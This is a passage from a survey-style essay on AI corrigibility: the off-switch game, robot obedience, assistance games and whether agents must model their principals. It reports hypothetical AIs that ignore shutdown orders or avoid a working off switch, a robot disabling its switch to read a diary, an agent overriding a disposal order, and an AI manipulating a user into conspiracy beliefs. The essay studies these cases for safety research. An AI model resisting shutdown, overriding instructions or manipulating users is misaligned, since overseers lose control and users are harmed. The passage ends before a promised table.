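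Sometimes a robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. They also consider adults who make mistakes mostly when little is at stake, which is more realistic than assuming a single error rate. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

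Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, again found that an AI that maximises the human's utility will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain what that utility is. Other agents can leave the switch alone because they were trained to have no preference about when they stop.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so designers can't solve the problem by making an agent as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty reduced the robot's usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. Their model also makes the person's decision the only source of information about what she wants. If the robot could learn the same thing from her diary, it might disable its off switch, read the diary and decide for itself.

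### When inference beats obedience

An agent that always obeys will carry out any mistaken orders a person gives. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares such an agent with a robot that infers a person's preferences from her orders and then does whatever best satisfies those preferences. In the paper's model, the value of each option is a weighted sum of its features, such as rent and commuting time, and the robot has to work out the weights.

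"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person always gives the best order. Otherwise, a robot that infers her preferences does better on average than one that always obeys, because it can combine evidence from many orders and recognise one that doesn't fit. It can gain this advantage only by sometimes disobeying. The more mistakes she makes, the larger the advantage eventually becomes, but the longer the robot takes to learn from her.

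All this assumes the assistant's model includes everything the woman cares about. Suppose three flats cost £1,000, £1,100 and £1,200 a month, with commutes of 20, 30 and 40 minutes. Under any fixed weighting of rent and commute, either the first or the third flat is at least as good as the middle one. She tells the assistant to book the middle flat because it is near her mother. If the assistant's model leaves out her mother, no weights can make the middle flat the single best choice, so the assistant treats the order as a mistake and books something else.

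In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but still did better than a robot that always obeyed. The researchers therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

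Misjudging how often the person errs did less harm, at least when the robot used maximum likelihood, which chooses the preferences that make her orders most probable. A robot using this method takes the same actions whatever error rate it assumes, while the theoretically optimal robot's actions can change with that rate.

Milli and colleagues also propose a fallback for robots that may have the wrong model. The robot obeys its first few orders, ten in their simulation, and for each one works out whether it would have obeyed if that had been its only order. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features should nearly always have obeyed. If the robot would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, so it continues to obey. Otherwise, it starts acting on its inferences. In the simulation, this helped robots with missing features and did not hurt robots with complete models.

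### When the model is wrong

People need an off switch mainly when something has gone wrong with the agent, and the error may be in its model of what they want. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), Carey (2017) argues that assistance games give little protection in this case.

In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the other half. The person knows which group she is in and tells the robot what to do. But in 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot counts the −50 as +54. The robot may still learn from her instructions which group she is in, but the risky action now looks better for both groups, so learning this doesn't change what it does. It also ignores an order to shut down, because it expects at least 2 from continuing and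 nothing from stopping.

This happens to someone in the second group in 5% of all cases. Her loss of 50 contributes −2.5 to the average, which outweighs anything the robot could gain in the other cases, so no way of instructing the robot would make it worth using. The theorems on deference don't apply here because they assume that the robot correctly infers what people want.

Programming the robot to obey every shutdown order helps, because the person can ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it starts on the risky one. This gives an average value of 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the situation in which its shutdown button works if it can.

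Carey also describes an error that Milli and colleagues' fallback doesn't catch. Suppose the robot represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. During the trial period it sees the person choose this action every time, so it predicts her perfectly and passes the test. When it then starts acting for itself, it always carries out the bad version, so if the good version was shutting down, it will never shut down.

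One reply is to give the robot a broader range of possibilities, as Milli and colleagues recommend. Carey answers that no practical system can reason about every possible set of values, and that the shortcuts practical systems use instead may contain errors. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's method corrects a mistake about how people signal their goals, but the true goal was already on the robot's list of possible goals. The method would not correct a reversed sign in the reward.

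Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* offers a better answer by separating deference from the task. The agent has five separate measures of utility. Deference, truthfulness and keeping its off switch accessible are among them, and they take strict priority over a limited reward for the task. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a version of the off-switch game where it can't observe everything. If the task reward had a sign error, the agent would still have its reason to defer. An error in the measure of deference could still be dangerous, but there is less to get right in that measure than in a specification of everything a person values.

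Carey proposes a small, separately verified module that watches for shutdown commands and can override the rest of the system. The rest of the system must have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. The module only has to recognise a command, so the agent might use a detailed model of the woman to find flats but almost no model of her to decide whether to stop.

### Scaling up

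Early assistance games had fewer than twenty possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes one with more than $10^{400}$, in which an assistant helps someone build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan. The assistant uses a neural network to predict the plan and the person's next actions, then searches for moves that would help. In tests with a simulated builder, an assistant trained with a standard method, which had to learn prediction and action together, gave almost no help.

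The assistant also needed a simulated person to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions and compared several ways of modelling them:

| Model of the builder | Prediction error on people building alone (lower is better) | Share of house built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Maximises reward (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
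| Imitates people | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitates people and plans ahead | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The models that assumed near-perfect rationality predicted people badly and built far too fast. Imitation alone predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated. The chosen model combined imitation with planning. An assistant trained with it cut the simulated builder's work from 245 actions to 179 and built about 26% of the house. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper saved only four actions.

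Real participants rated the first assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person removed one block, it worked out the right height and removed the other excess blocks. This is good evidence that inference can help an agent accept correction, although the plan stayed the same throughout each session. Laidlaw and colleagues describe how to train language models in the same way but leave the training to future work.

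A more recent paper, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), allows goals to change. In each round, the person has a possibly different preference and takes an action, the assistant responds, and both receive the same reward. The paper gives the first efficient learning methods with guarantees for such games. Over many rounds, the players' average reward approaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

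Their assistant serves a person without inferring her preferences. For each action she might take, it keeps a separate record of which responses have earned rewards, and adjusts as those rewards change. Her actions are informative mostly because of the strategy she follows. This counts against the view that serving someone always requires inferring what she wants. But this assistant sees the true reward after every round, while an assistant searching for a flat may not find out for months whether the woman is happy there.

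The guarantee also requires that the sequence of preferences doesn't depend on what the players do. Suppose there are three possible preferences and the person has only two signals. An opponent who chose each new preference after studying the play so far could limit the players to success in half the rounds, even though the best fixed strategies would have succeeded in at least two thirds. No amount of learning would eliminate this difference. A real person is not such an opponent, but the guarantee doesn't apply if her wishes respond to what the assistant does.

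### Corrigibility as the only goal

An agent that acts on accurate inferences can still leave a person with less control than she would like. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) instead propose training language models whose only overriding goal is to empower a designated principal to guide, correct and control them. An agent that also had other goals might have reason to resist correction to protect those goals. In this proposal, obedience follows from the single goal, because giving instructions is one way a principal corrects the agent.

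Suppose the principal tells the agent to throw away all the food in the pantry, and the agent gives the unexpired tins to a food bank instead. Potham and Harms count this as a failure of corrigibility, because the agent was pursuing a goal other than keeping her in control. In an assistance game, the same act might count as a success if the agent inferred that she would be pleased.

They suggest that an agent could keep its understanding of the principal in places such as the conversation, a standing prompt, an external memory or the model's own weights. They also suggest that corrigibility may reinforce itself, since a nearly corrigible agent would help its principal fix the remaining faults. These are plans and hypotheses, and according to Wilbin's write-up of an interview recorded in October 2025, Harms noted that essentially no empirical work had followed.

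To leave a principal in control, an agent has to represent what she could do if she wanted something else. In another of Potham and Harms's examples, the agent finds the refrigerator door open. If it closes the door and she wanted it open, she can open it again, but if it wrongly leaves the door open, the food may spoil, which she can't undo. So the agent closes the door and tells her. It only needs to work out which mistake she could still correct, not whether she is more likely to want the door open or closed.

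Before signing a lease for the woman, a corrigible assistant would similarly need to know whether she could still get out of it if she changed her mind next week. This depends on what she would say if she wanted to stop, whether she would learn in time that she needed to say it, and whether saying it would still work. The assistant doesn't need to predict whether she will change her mind.

The agent also has to represent what she would have wanted if it had acted differently, because its promotion of a flat may be part of the reason she asks for that flat. One possible test compares her wishes with what they would have been if the agent had briefly done nothing. This requires a causal model of her, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* proves that perfect predictions alone may not be enough.

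Control is harder to measure than these examples suggest. One could measure how much information her instructions carry about the agent's later behaviour, much as empowerment measures the effect of a person's actions. If she can choose between four searches and the assistant always runs the one she names, her instructions carry two bits. But they would also carry two bits if the assistant consistently matched each name to a different wrong search, so that "cheapest" got her the largest flats and "largest" the cheapest. She could regain control by learning which name runs which search, or the assistant could learn what she means by her words.

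## The view that "contains a model" is too weak a claim to settle the question

In the abstract internal model principle, a "model" is a one-to-one correspondence between the states of the controller and those of the exosystem. An assistant that runs a different wrong search for each of the woman's instructions also responds to her wishes one to one, but it never gives her what she wants. Critics object that such correspondences are easy to come by, so a proof that an agent contains one reveals little about the agent.

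### Correspondence by accident

Suppose a kitchen clock and a station clock run at the same rate. Treat the station clock as the exosystem and the kitchen clock as the controller, and call a joint state good if the two agree. If they start in agreement, they stay that way. The kitchen clock's next position depends only on its present one, and it has a different position for each position of the station clock. The theorem's conditions therefore hold, and by the theorem the kitchen clock contains a model of the station clock. But if somebody moves the station clock's hands, the kitchen clock carries on as before. The same conclusion follows for the agent on the ring of twelve squares, although that agent would stop and wait if somebody moved its target.

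Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, describes a bicycle with a suspension spring. The exosystem is the ground under the front wheel, described by its height and its next change in height. The plant is the frame, the controller is the spring, and regulation is perfect whenever the bicycle is level. Thobani supposes that the ground flattens out, with each change in height half the previous one until the changes become negligible and stop. A ride that begins with a rise of 0.8 units ends on level ground 1.55 units above where it started.

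Higher ground pushes harder on the spring, so each height corresponds to one spring length. The spring's length therefore follows a rule that mirrors the one the ground's height follows. On level ground the length stops changing, as an error-driven controller should. Thobani finds that all the theorem's assumptions hold. But nothing on the bicycle uses the spring's length to predict the ground, and the length matches the ground only because the ground is pushing on the spring at that moment. If the rider lifts the wheel, the spring no longer carries any information about the ground.

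One could amend the theorem to require that the controller keep matching the exosystem without any influence from it. The spring would fail this test, but Thobani has another example that passes. A radioactive rock lies on a beach where a wave arrives every hour, alternately high and low. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock up the beach, beyond the reach of later waves. If the first wave is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed for good. The rock's radiation changes predictably, so it can serve as a clock that distinguishes even hours from odd ones. The rock's place and the hour together determine which wave is arriving:

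| Where the rock lies | Even hour | Odd hour |
|---|---|---|
| Beach | High | Low |
| Seabed | Low | High |

Now group the rock's four states by the wave that goes with them. Let A mean "beach at an even hour or seabed at an odd hour", and let B mean the other two. The theorem's conditions then hold:

1. *Staying in good states.* The rock has no task, so every state can count as good.
2. *Running on its own.* An hour after any A state the rock is in a B state, and an hour after any B state it is in an A state. Later waves don't affect this.
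3. *Detectability.* High waves always go with A and low waves with B, so the rock's state distinguishes them.

Each kind of wave also corresponds to exactly one settled state. The rock's rule, A then B then A, is therefore a copy of the waves' rule, and the rock contains a model of the waves.

Thobani shows that the same method works for anything with a clock and a lasting trace of how the exosystem started. Suppose the woman's goals followed a fixed rule from the day she began her search, and her first message revealed the starting point. An assistant with a clock and a saved copy of that message would then "contain a model" of her changing goals, because one could group its states by what she wants at each moment. This would be true even if it sent her the cheapest flats for all six weeks.

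The grouping is the suspicious step. Without it, each wave corresponds to two states of the rock, and the theorem no longer applies. Thobani points out that nobody could use the groups to forecast waves without an independent way to tell which group the rock is in. A list of each group's members would be infinitely long, because the clock never repeats a state. For waves this simple, a person could work out the hour from the radiation and check whether it was even, but then the pattern of the waves would be in that person's arithmetic, not in the rock.

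### A theorem close to a definition

The proof of the theorem raises a similar doubt. It uses the conditions on feedback and detectability to show that no two settled states share a controller state. If we assume this instead of proving it, the rest follows immediately.

In this simplified form, the theorem establishes little more than that renaming a system's states preserves the order in which they occur. By that standard, someone who wrote 1 for "low rent", 2 for "short commute" and 3 for "spare room" would have a list of numbers that models the woman's search. The simplified theorem is closer to a definition of "internal model" than to a discovery about controllers.

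A more informative definition measures how much the controller's *plan* reveals about where the whole system is going. The plan is the state the controller would enter next from each joint state. For example, a room that is cold or warm and a heater that is on or off have four joint states. If we know nothing about the dynamics, any state could follow any state, so there are $4^4 = 256$ possible rules for how the system changes. If the plan is for the heater to be on next when the room is cold now and off when it is warm, we know the heater's half of the next state but not the room's. Each state then has two possible successors, which leaves $2^4 = 16$ rules.

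Under this definition, having a model is a matter of degree. A controller with only one state wouldn't rule anything out, while one with a different state for every joint state would leave only one possible rule. But the two clocks still qualify, since anyone who knows that they agree can deduce the station clock's whole cycle from the kitchen clock's. The definition also doesn't depend on whether the controller achieves anything.

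*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* locates the model in a designer's or theorist's description of the two systems, which it distinguishes from a mechanism inside the controller. The paper also proves that one can read the controller's states as beliefs about the exosystem. These beliefs change at every step, but no observation affects them while tracking is perfect. An assistant that raised the woman's rent ceiling by £10 every Monday would have beliefs of this kind. They would be right as long as the drift continued, and her messages would not change them.

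*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) uses an even weaker notion, in which a regulator contains a model if knowing the regulator shortens the shortest complete description of the world. A thermostat might contain a slight model of its owner in this sense, because the range of its dial reveals something about the temperatures she likes.

### Beliefs that an observer supplies

Virgo and colleagues accept that models depend partly on who is describing the system, and build a theorem on that basis. An observer decides what counts as the agent and which joint states of agent and environment are good. The agent is a *good regulator* if there is some non-empty set $R$ of good joint states that the system never leaves once it is inside. The observer can then attribute beliefs to the agent. When the agent is in state $x$, it believes that the environment is in one of the states that accompany $x$ in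 $R$:

$$\psi(x) = \{\, y : (x, y) \in R \,\}$$

Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change consistently. After each action and sensor reading, the new belief includes every possibility a careful reasoner would still allow. It may also include some the reasoner would rule out, as if the agent had forgotten part of the evidence. The proof doesn't require the controller to run on its own, so it covers many agents that the internal model principle leaves out.

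Their example of a good set is a room between 19 and 25 degrees. Suppose a thermostat turns the heater on at 20 degrees or below and off at 23 or above, and the room warms by one degree per step with the heater on and cools by one degree per step with it off. The room then cycles between 20 and 23 degrees. If $R$ contains only the joint states in this cycle, the thermostat believes that the room is at 20, 21 or 22 degrees when the heater is on, and at 21, 22 or 23 when it is off.

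Another observer might choose the largest possible $R$, which includes states that lead into the cycle. That observer would describe the same thermostat as believing that the room is at 19 to 24 degrees when the heater is on, and at 20 to 25 when it is off. The theorem allows both descriptions, and nothing in the thermostat makes either the right one.

Now add the owner to the environment, and suppose she set the dial either because she felt cold or because she expects guests. In every state, the thermostat believes that one or the other is true. No reading from its thermometer ever narrows this down, so its model of her reasons is trivial. (If she turns the dial up, the room is outside the new range until it warms, so the theorem applies only if the good states allow for a delay.)

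People attributed beliefs to machines long before this theorem. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, held that doing so is sometimes correct if done conservatively. A conservative account might credit the thermostat with believing that the room is too cold, too hot or about right, but none of these beliefs is about the owner.

Virgo and colleagues give a doorstop as an example of a trivial model. It has only one state, so it can have only one belief, however complicated. At the other extreme, a detective questions witnesses and eliminates suspects, and the beliefs attributed to the detective would reflect what the detective had found out. Because the theorem covers both, Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers of regulators must always begin by building a model.

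An observer can therefore attribute beliefs about the woman to any assistant that serves her well enough to count as a good regulator. It matters more whether those beliefs narrow as the assistant reads her messages. If the assistant stores only "wants a spare room", the hospital appointment in her calendar can't change what it believes about her mother.

### What a stronger notion requires

Thobani suggests that a genuine model makes predictions that represent something in the target, and that an agent can use those predictions to guide what it does. The two-clocks example suggests that the model must also change when somebody changes the target.

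In the flat search, a prediction would be a state of the assistant that represents what the woman will want next week and that could turn out to be wrong. The assistant should be able to maintain this prediction for a while without new messages. Thobani doesn't require the model to be completely independent of its target, since a model that nothing could correct would soon be useless.

The assistant must also use the prediction. If it would run the same searches whatever the prediction was, the prediction plays no part in serving her. Researchers can test this by altering the internal state and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Weinstein, Alshammari and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Internal Model Principle For Robots* that finding a matching structure is not enough. They prove that, under certain conditions, a robot whose internal state always determines what its sensors read must have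 an internal structure that matches its surroundings. This structure can emerge without being anyone's goal. Weinstein and colleagues also hold that the link between an internal state and its meaning is arbitrary, like that between a word and what it stands for.

Finally, the prediction must depend on her. If she had turned down the job across town, the assistant should have predicted something else. The examples so far meet these requirements to different degrees:

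| System and target | Predicts without current input | Guides action | Changes if the target is changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle spring and the ground | No | No | Yes |
| Kitchen clock and station clock | Yes | No | No |
| Rock and the waves | Only after someone groups its states | No | No |
| Thermostat and the room | No | Yes | Yes |
| Thermostat and its owner's reasons | No | No | No |
| Drift state $v$ and a steadily rising goal | Yes | Yes | Yes |

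The last row is the drift-learning agent from the worked example, which uses its state $v$ to predict each rise and adjust its output to match. If the goal began to rise by 2 per step, $v$ would settle at 2. A single number can therefore meet all three requirements while containing no information about why the goal moves.

### What alignment would need from a theorem

How strong a theorem we need depends on what we hope or fear the agent will do. An assistant that only has to keep up with the woman's goals needs to use predictions and correct them.

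To plan how to manipulate its user, an assistant would need a causal model of her and would have to use it when choosing what to do. A theorem with consequences for corrigibility would therefore have to show that the agent uses its model this way and that the model responds to changes, including the agent's own actions. A one-to-one correspondence shows neither, so it gives no reason to think that an assistant will manipulate its user or that it understands her.

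Developers who inspect an agent's model of its user also need to know whether the state they are reading drives the agent's behaviour. If it doesn't, they could find an accurate description of the user, approve of it, and learn nothing about what the agent will do next.

The abstract internal model principle leaves out the agent's effect on its principal. Virgo and colleagues allow the agent to affect its environment, but the beliefs they attribute to it may be trivial. The results of Richens and colleagues come closer to settling the question, since a model recovered from the agent's choices must be relevant to how the agent acts. But these results don't show where in the agent the model is.

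### The case for the weak notion

In the comments on *The internal model principle: a straightforward explanation*, a reader complains that the theorem seems to assume its conclusion. The person replying largely concedes this, but adds that Wonham claims the assumptions hold naturally in real controllers that work. If so, the theorem describes something about those controllers, even though a rock can satisfy it too.

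In engineering, the linear version of the internal model principle rules out many designs, so its requirement to contain a model is not one that everything meets. Engineers write down the controller's equations before they look for a model in them, and they can't regroup the controller's states afterwards to make one appear. *Feedback Optimization of Dynamical Systems in Time-Varying Environments* (2025) applies the principle to algorithms that use feedback to steer a system towards its best operating point while outside disturbances keep moving that point. It proves that exact tracking requires an internal state that copies the disturbance, possibly in different coordinates. The existing algorithms it examines contain a model of a constant signal only, so they can track exactly only when the disturbance is constant.

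Sometimes the copy becomes visible only after someone describes the system differently. Bin and colleagues discuss a controller that bioengineers have built in *E. coli*. One molecule is produced at a fixed rate $y_0$, the target, and another at a rate equal to the output $y$ that the controller regulates. The two molecules bind and put each other out of action. Their amounts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, change as follows:

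$$\dot x_1 = y_0 - \eta x_1 x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = y - \eta x_1 x_2$$

Neither amount is a running total of the error. But subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}(x_1 - x_2) = y_0 - y$$

so the difference between the two amounts is the integrator that the principle requires. If the target is 5 and the output is 3, the difference grows by 2 per unit of time until the output catches up.

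Like the grouping of the rock's states, this depends on a choice of description. However, the difference comes from the controller's own equations, and one can find it without knowing what the disturbance is doing. It also affects the output, whereas the rock's groups affect nothing. Someone who wanted to keep the weak notion could therefore exclude the rock by allowing only descriptions of the controller that don't refer to the thing it is supposed to model.

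Even with that restriction, the notion has little bearing on systems that don't need exact regulation. *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales* (2026) reviews habituation, in which a system responds less and less to a repeated stimulus, such as a train of pulses. The simplest circuits that do this contain no internal model of the pulse train. The review conjectures that a system would need such a model to reject the pulses perfectly, but notes that partial rejection is enough for organisms and may even be better for them.

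An assistant could work the same way. Suppose the woman asks every Sunday night about moving to the coast and drops the idea every Monday. The assistant could spend less time on the question each week without representing weeks. It would still waste a few minutes every Sunday, and it would be slow to react if one Sunday she meant it.

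## Whether people satisfy the assumptions of the internal model principle

The internal model principle covers only agents that end up following a person's goals exactly. It doesn't apply to an assistant that wastes a few minutes every Sunday, because that assistant has a tracking error. The principle also assumes that the person's goals change by a fixed rule which the agent can't affect, and that the agent needs no outside input once its tracking error is zero. The woman looking for a flat doesn't fit any of these conditions neatly.

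### Noise and tolerated errors

*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* describes a common case that the theorem leaves out, in which a controller uses error feedback, there is some noise, and a small error still counts as success. Suppose the assistant's rent filter is at £1,200 and anything within £20 of the woman's ceiling is good enough. An assistant that corrects half of each gap would move the filter to £1,195 if her ceiling is £1,190, and to £1,205 if it is £1,210. The assistant starts in the same state in both cases, and the error is within the margin, but its next state depends on her ceiling. This breaks the theorem's condition that, while the error is acceptable, the controller's next state depends only on its current one. The assistant can't avoid this by ignoring small gaps, because the next random change might take her ceiling outside the margin.

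The proof then fails, but a model may still be useful. Suppose her ceiling rises by £10 a week on average, with random variation of typical size $\sigma$, and the assistant must set its filter before it learns the new ceiling. If it uses last week's ceiling, its root-mean-square error (a measure of typical error) is $\sqrt{10^2 + \sigma^2}$. Adding £10 for the drift reduces the error to $\sigma$.

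| Random variation | Typical error using last week's ceiling | Typical error allowing for the drift |
|---|---|---|
| £3 | £10.44 | £3 |
| £10 | £14.14 | £10 |
| £30 | £31.62 | £30 |

If the woman will accept a typical error of £12, the assistant needs a model of the drift only when the variation is £10. With less variation, it can stay within that error without the model, and with more, it can't do so even with the model.

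Bin, Astolfi and Marconi (2021), in *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model*, define two aims weaker than zero error. In approximate regulation the final error stays within some bound, and in practical regulation the designer can make that bound as small as desired by tuning the controller. Their theorems cover what a controller with an internal model can achieve, but don't prove that every controller with a small error must contain an approximate internal model. The results on agents with low regret come closer to proving this, but they assume the agent is competent at many different tasks or bets.

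The theorem also assumes that the exosystem is deterministic. No real assistant could track the woman exactly, whether or not she satisfies this assumption. If her changes are truly random, no assistant can predict them. But she may seem unpredictable only because the description of her leaves out the causes of her choices, such as her mother's health and her employer's plans. With those included, her goals might follow a fixed rule. To track her perfectly, an assistant's state would then have to depend on whether her mother was going to fall ill in the fifth week, before anyone had noticed a symptom.

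Time is also a problem, because the theorem describes behaviour after the early errors have gone. With a step of one week and a drift of £10, the drift-learning agent from the worked example would still be about £11 behind when the six-week search ended, and the simple agent would be almost £20 behind. The drift state would help, but neither agent would have reached settled behaviour.

### Nonlinear responses

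In a stable linear system, a signal at one frequency eventually produces a response at that frequency only. A fault may change the size or timing of the response, but the same oscillator inside the controller can still cancel it. Nonlinear systems also produce new frequencies. Squaring a sine wave, for example, gives a constant and an oscillation twice as fast:

$$\sin^2 t = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos 2t$$

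People's responses are often nonlinear. The woman might ignore a £5 difference in rent but refuse to look at a flat that costs £50 more.

For a broad class of nonlinear systems, a finite controller can reach zero error if the system is exactly as the designer assumed. Bin and colleagues restate this earlier result, then prove that some problems have no robust solution of this kind. In their counterexample, the exosystem produces a sine wave and the controller has to hold a quantity $x$ at zero:

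$$\dot x = \sin t + q(t) + u$$

Here $u$ is the controller's command and $q$ is a small distortion that the designer didn't expect. To keep $x$ at zero, the controller must produce $u = -\sin t - q(t)$. The distortion is a continuous function of the exosystem's state, and by choosing that function one can make $q$ any sufficiently small mixture of a constant and $N$ frequencies:

$$q(t) = a_0 + a_1\cos(t - \phi_1) + \cdots + a_N\cos(Nt - \phi_N)$$

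This mixture has $2N+1$ adjustable numbers: the constant $a_0$, and a size $a_n$ and a timing $\phi_n$ for each frequency. A robust controller would have to generate every such mixture, and only the starting state could determine which one. If the controller has ten variables and the exosystem two, a smooth rule can't turn their twelve starting values into every combination of thirteen numbers, so the controller can't generate every mixture of a constant and six frequencies. A larger controller fails in the same way when there are enough frequencies, however small the permitted distortions are.

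The exosystem follows its original rule throughout. By analogy, an assistant could have a perfect copy of the process behind the woman's goals and still fail to follow them exactly, because the world responded unexpectedly to its actions. In such a case no smooth, finite agent tracks exactly and robustly, so a theorem about what such agents contain doesn't apply to any agent that exists.

This result covers only some problems and uses a very permissive definition of a small change. It leaves open whether controllers that jump between states, or have infinitely many variables, could do better. Language models choose discrete words, so an agent built on one may fall outside the proof. Bin and colleagues point out, however, that implementing either kind of controller may require approximations that make regulation inexact. They conclude that designers who want robustness in uncertain nonlinear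 systems should aim for approximate regulation.

They also prove a more encouraging result for repeating signals. Suppose a controller contains oscillators for a constant and for the first $d$ frequencies of some period, such as a week. If small nonlinear changes leave the whole loop stable, and the oscillators settle into a pattern with that period, the remaining error averages zero and has no component at any of those $d$ frequencies. This holds even if the changes affect the exosystem.

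To see why, write $\eta$ for the oscillators' state and $e$ for the error that drives them. They obey an equation $p(\tfrac{d}{dt})\,\eta = e$, where $p$ is a polynomial with a root at $i\omega_k$ for each built-in frequency $\omega_k$. The components of $e$ and $\eta$ at that frequency therefore satisfy

$$e_k = p(i\omega_k)\,\eta_k = 0$$

Any error left at that frequency would keep pushing the oscillator in time with its own swing, so the oscillator would never settle.

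A heating controller with $d = 3$ needs seven variables for each quantity it regulates. It can remove errors that repeat once, twice or three times a week, but not the difference between day and night, which repeats seven times a week. To remove that too, it needs $d = 7$ and fifteen variables. A controller that can't track a whole pattern perfectly can therefore still track exactly the parts it models. The result applies better to a person's habits than to the events of the flat search, since job offers and illnesses don't arrive on a weekly schedule.

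### Controllers that learn the pattern

A controller doesn't always need its designer to supply the pattern. In nonlinear problems, the difficult part is often finding the rule that turns the controller's internal state into the command that holds the error at zero. Mathematicians can show that such a rule exists in many cases, but there is no general formula for it. In *Nonparametric Steady-State Learning for Nonlinear Output Feedback Regulation*, Wang, Guay and Braatz (2024) have the controller work out the rule while running. It arranges signals from its internal model in a grid where each row repeats the previous one shifted by one place, and uses the grid to find the pattern the command must follow. They tested the method in simulations of a magnetic levitation system, an electrical generator and a ship's steering.

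*Nonadaptive Learning in Robust Nonlinear Output Regulation* (Wang, Guay and Braatz, 2026) gives explicit conditions for choosing the controller's settings. It proves that when these conditions are met, the error disappears whatever state the controlled system starts in, even if the command affects the output only through a long chain of intermediate variables.

These methods reach zero error robustly because they restrict the signals. The outside signal must be a combination of constants and sine waves, and the required command must be a polynomial in that signal. If the polynomial is cubic and the signal is a single oscillation, the command contains at most a constant and three frequencies. A finite controller can handle the resulting seven adjustable numbers, but the counterexample allows any number of frequencies.

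This work supports the case for learned models, because a controller can learn part of its copy from its own errors. It gives much less support to the claim that an assistant could track this woman exactly. Her goal stays constant for a couple of weeks at a time, so a fast enough controller could settle during each interval, but these methods would not predict the job offer.

### Influence on the principal

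In the theorem, the exosystem's next state depends only on its present state. Carroll and colleagues give a definition that makes it possible to state the same condition for a person. Let $\pi$ be the AI's policy, and let $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ be the policy of always doing nothing. The AI influences the person if her cognitive states over $H$ steps have a different probability distribution under the two policies:

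$$P(\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

A principal is independent in the theorem's sense only if no policy the assistant might follow influences her. She probably doesn't meet this condition if the assistant chooses which flats she sees.

Even mild influence can make an agent look better than it is. The simple agent from the worked example corrects half of its error at each step, and settles 2 behind a goal that rises by 1. Suppose the goal is also drawn halfway towards the agent's output at each step:

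$$r(t+1) = r(t) + 1 - 0.5\,e(t)$$

The error now settles at 1 instead of 2. The agent works as before, but its lag slows the goal's rise to only 0.5 per step. If each unit is £10 of rent, the woman's ceiling rises by £35 in six weeks instead of £60. Someone who measured only the tracking error would conclude that the assistant had become twice as good.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and if it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. He judges what the AI does as follows:

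| Bob's state | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the AI maximises the total satisfaction he feels across all steps. Over two steps, doing nothing is worth 20 and showing him conspiracy theories is worth $-100 + 100 = 0$. Over three steps, doing nothing is worth 30 and showing him conspiracy theories is worth $-100 + 100 + 100 = 100$. So an AI that plans three steps ahead turns him into a conspiracy theorist, even though he objects at the start.

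After the first step, the tracking error is zero in both outcomes, because Bob either wants conspiracy theories and gets them, or wants none and gets none. The AI also needs only one internal state to keep tracking him in either case, because his goals have stopped changing. An agent can thus reduce the modelling that exact tracking requires by making the person it follows more predictable. Planning such influence in advance would require a causal model, but an agent could also learn to repeat a successful action without representing why it succeeded.

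One could try to make the theorem apply by treating the person and the assistant as a single system. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* proves a version in which the controller models the whole loop, including the plant and itself. This version drops the assumption that each state of the exosystem has exactly one settled state of the loop, which the paper describes as hard to justify in practice. The proof requires only that nothing outside the whole loop influences it, so it would still work if the controller influenced the exosystem. But the resulting model may be very coarse. For Bob's AI, the model has only one state, so it contains no information about how Bob came to want what he wants.

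Influence also depends on how far ahead the AI plans. Carroll and colleagues consider a person who can change permanently from one cognitive state to another. An AI that maximises satisfaction at each moment will cause the change if the change allows a higher average reward in the long run and the AI plans far enough ahead. Shorter planning doesn't reliably prevent influence. Clickbait pleases users at once but loses their trust later, so a system may choose it when it wouldn't if it planned further ahead.

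### Which version of the person counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight criteria for serving someone whose preferences can change. The table below applies them to Bob over three steps, starting from his natural state:

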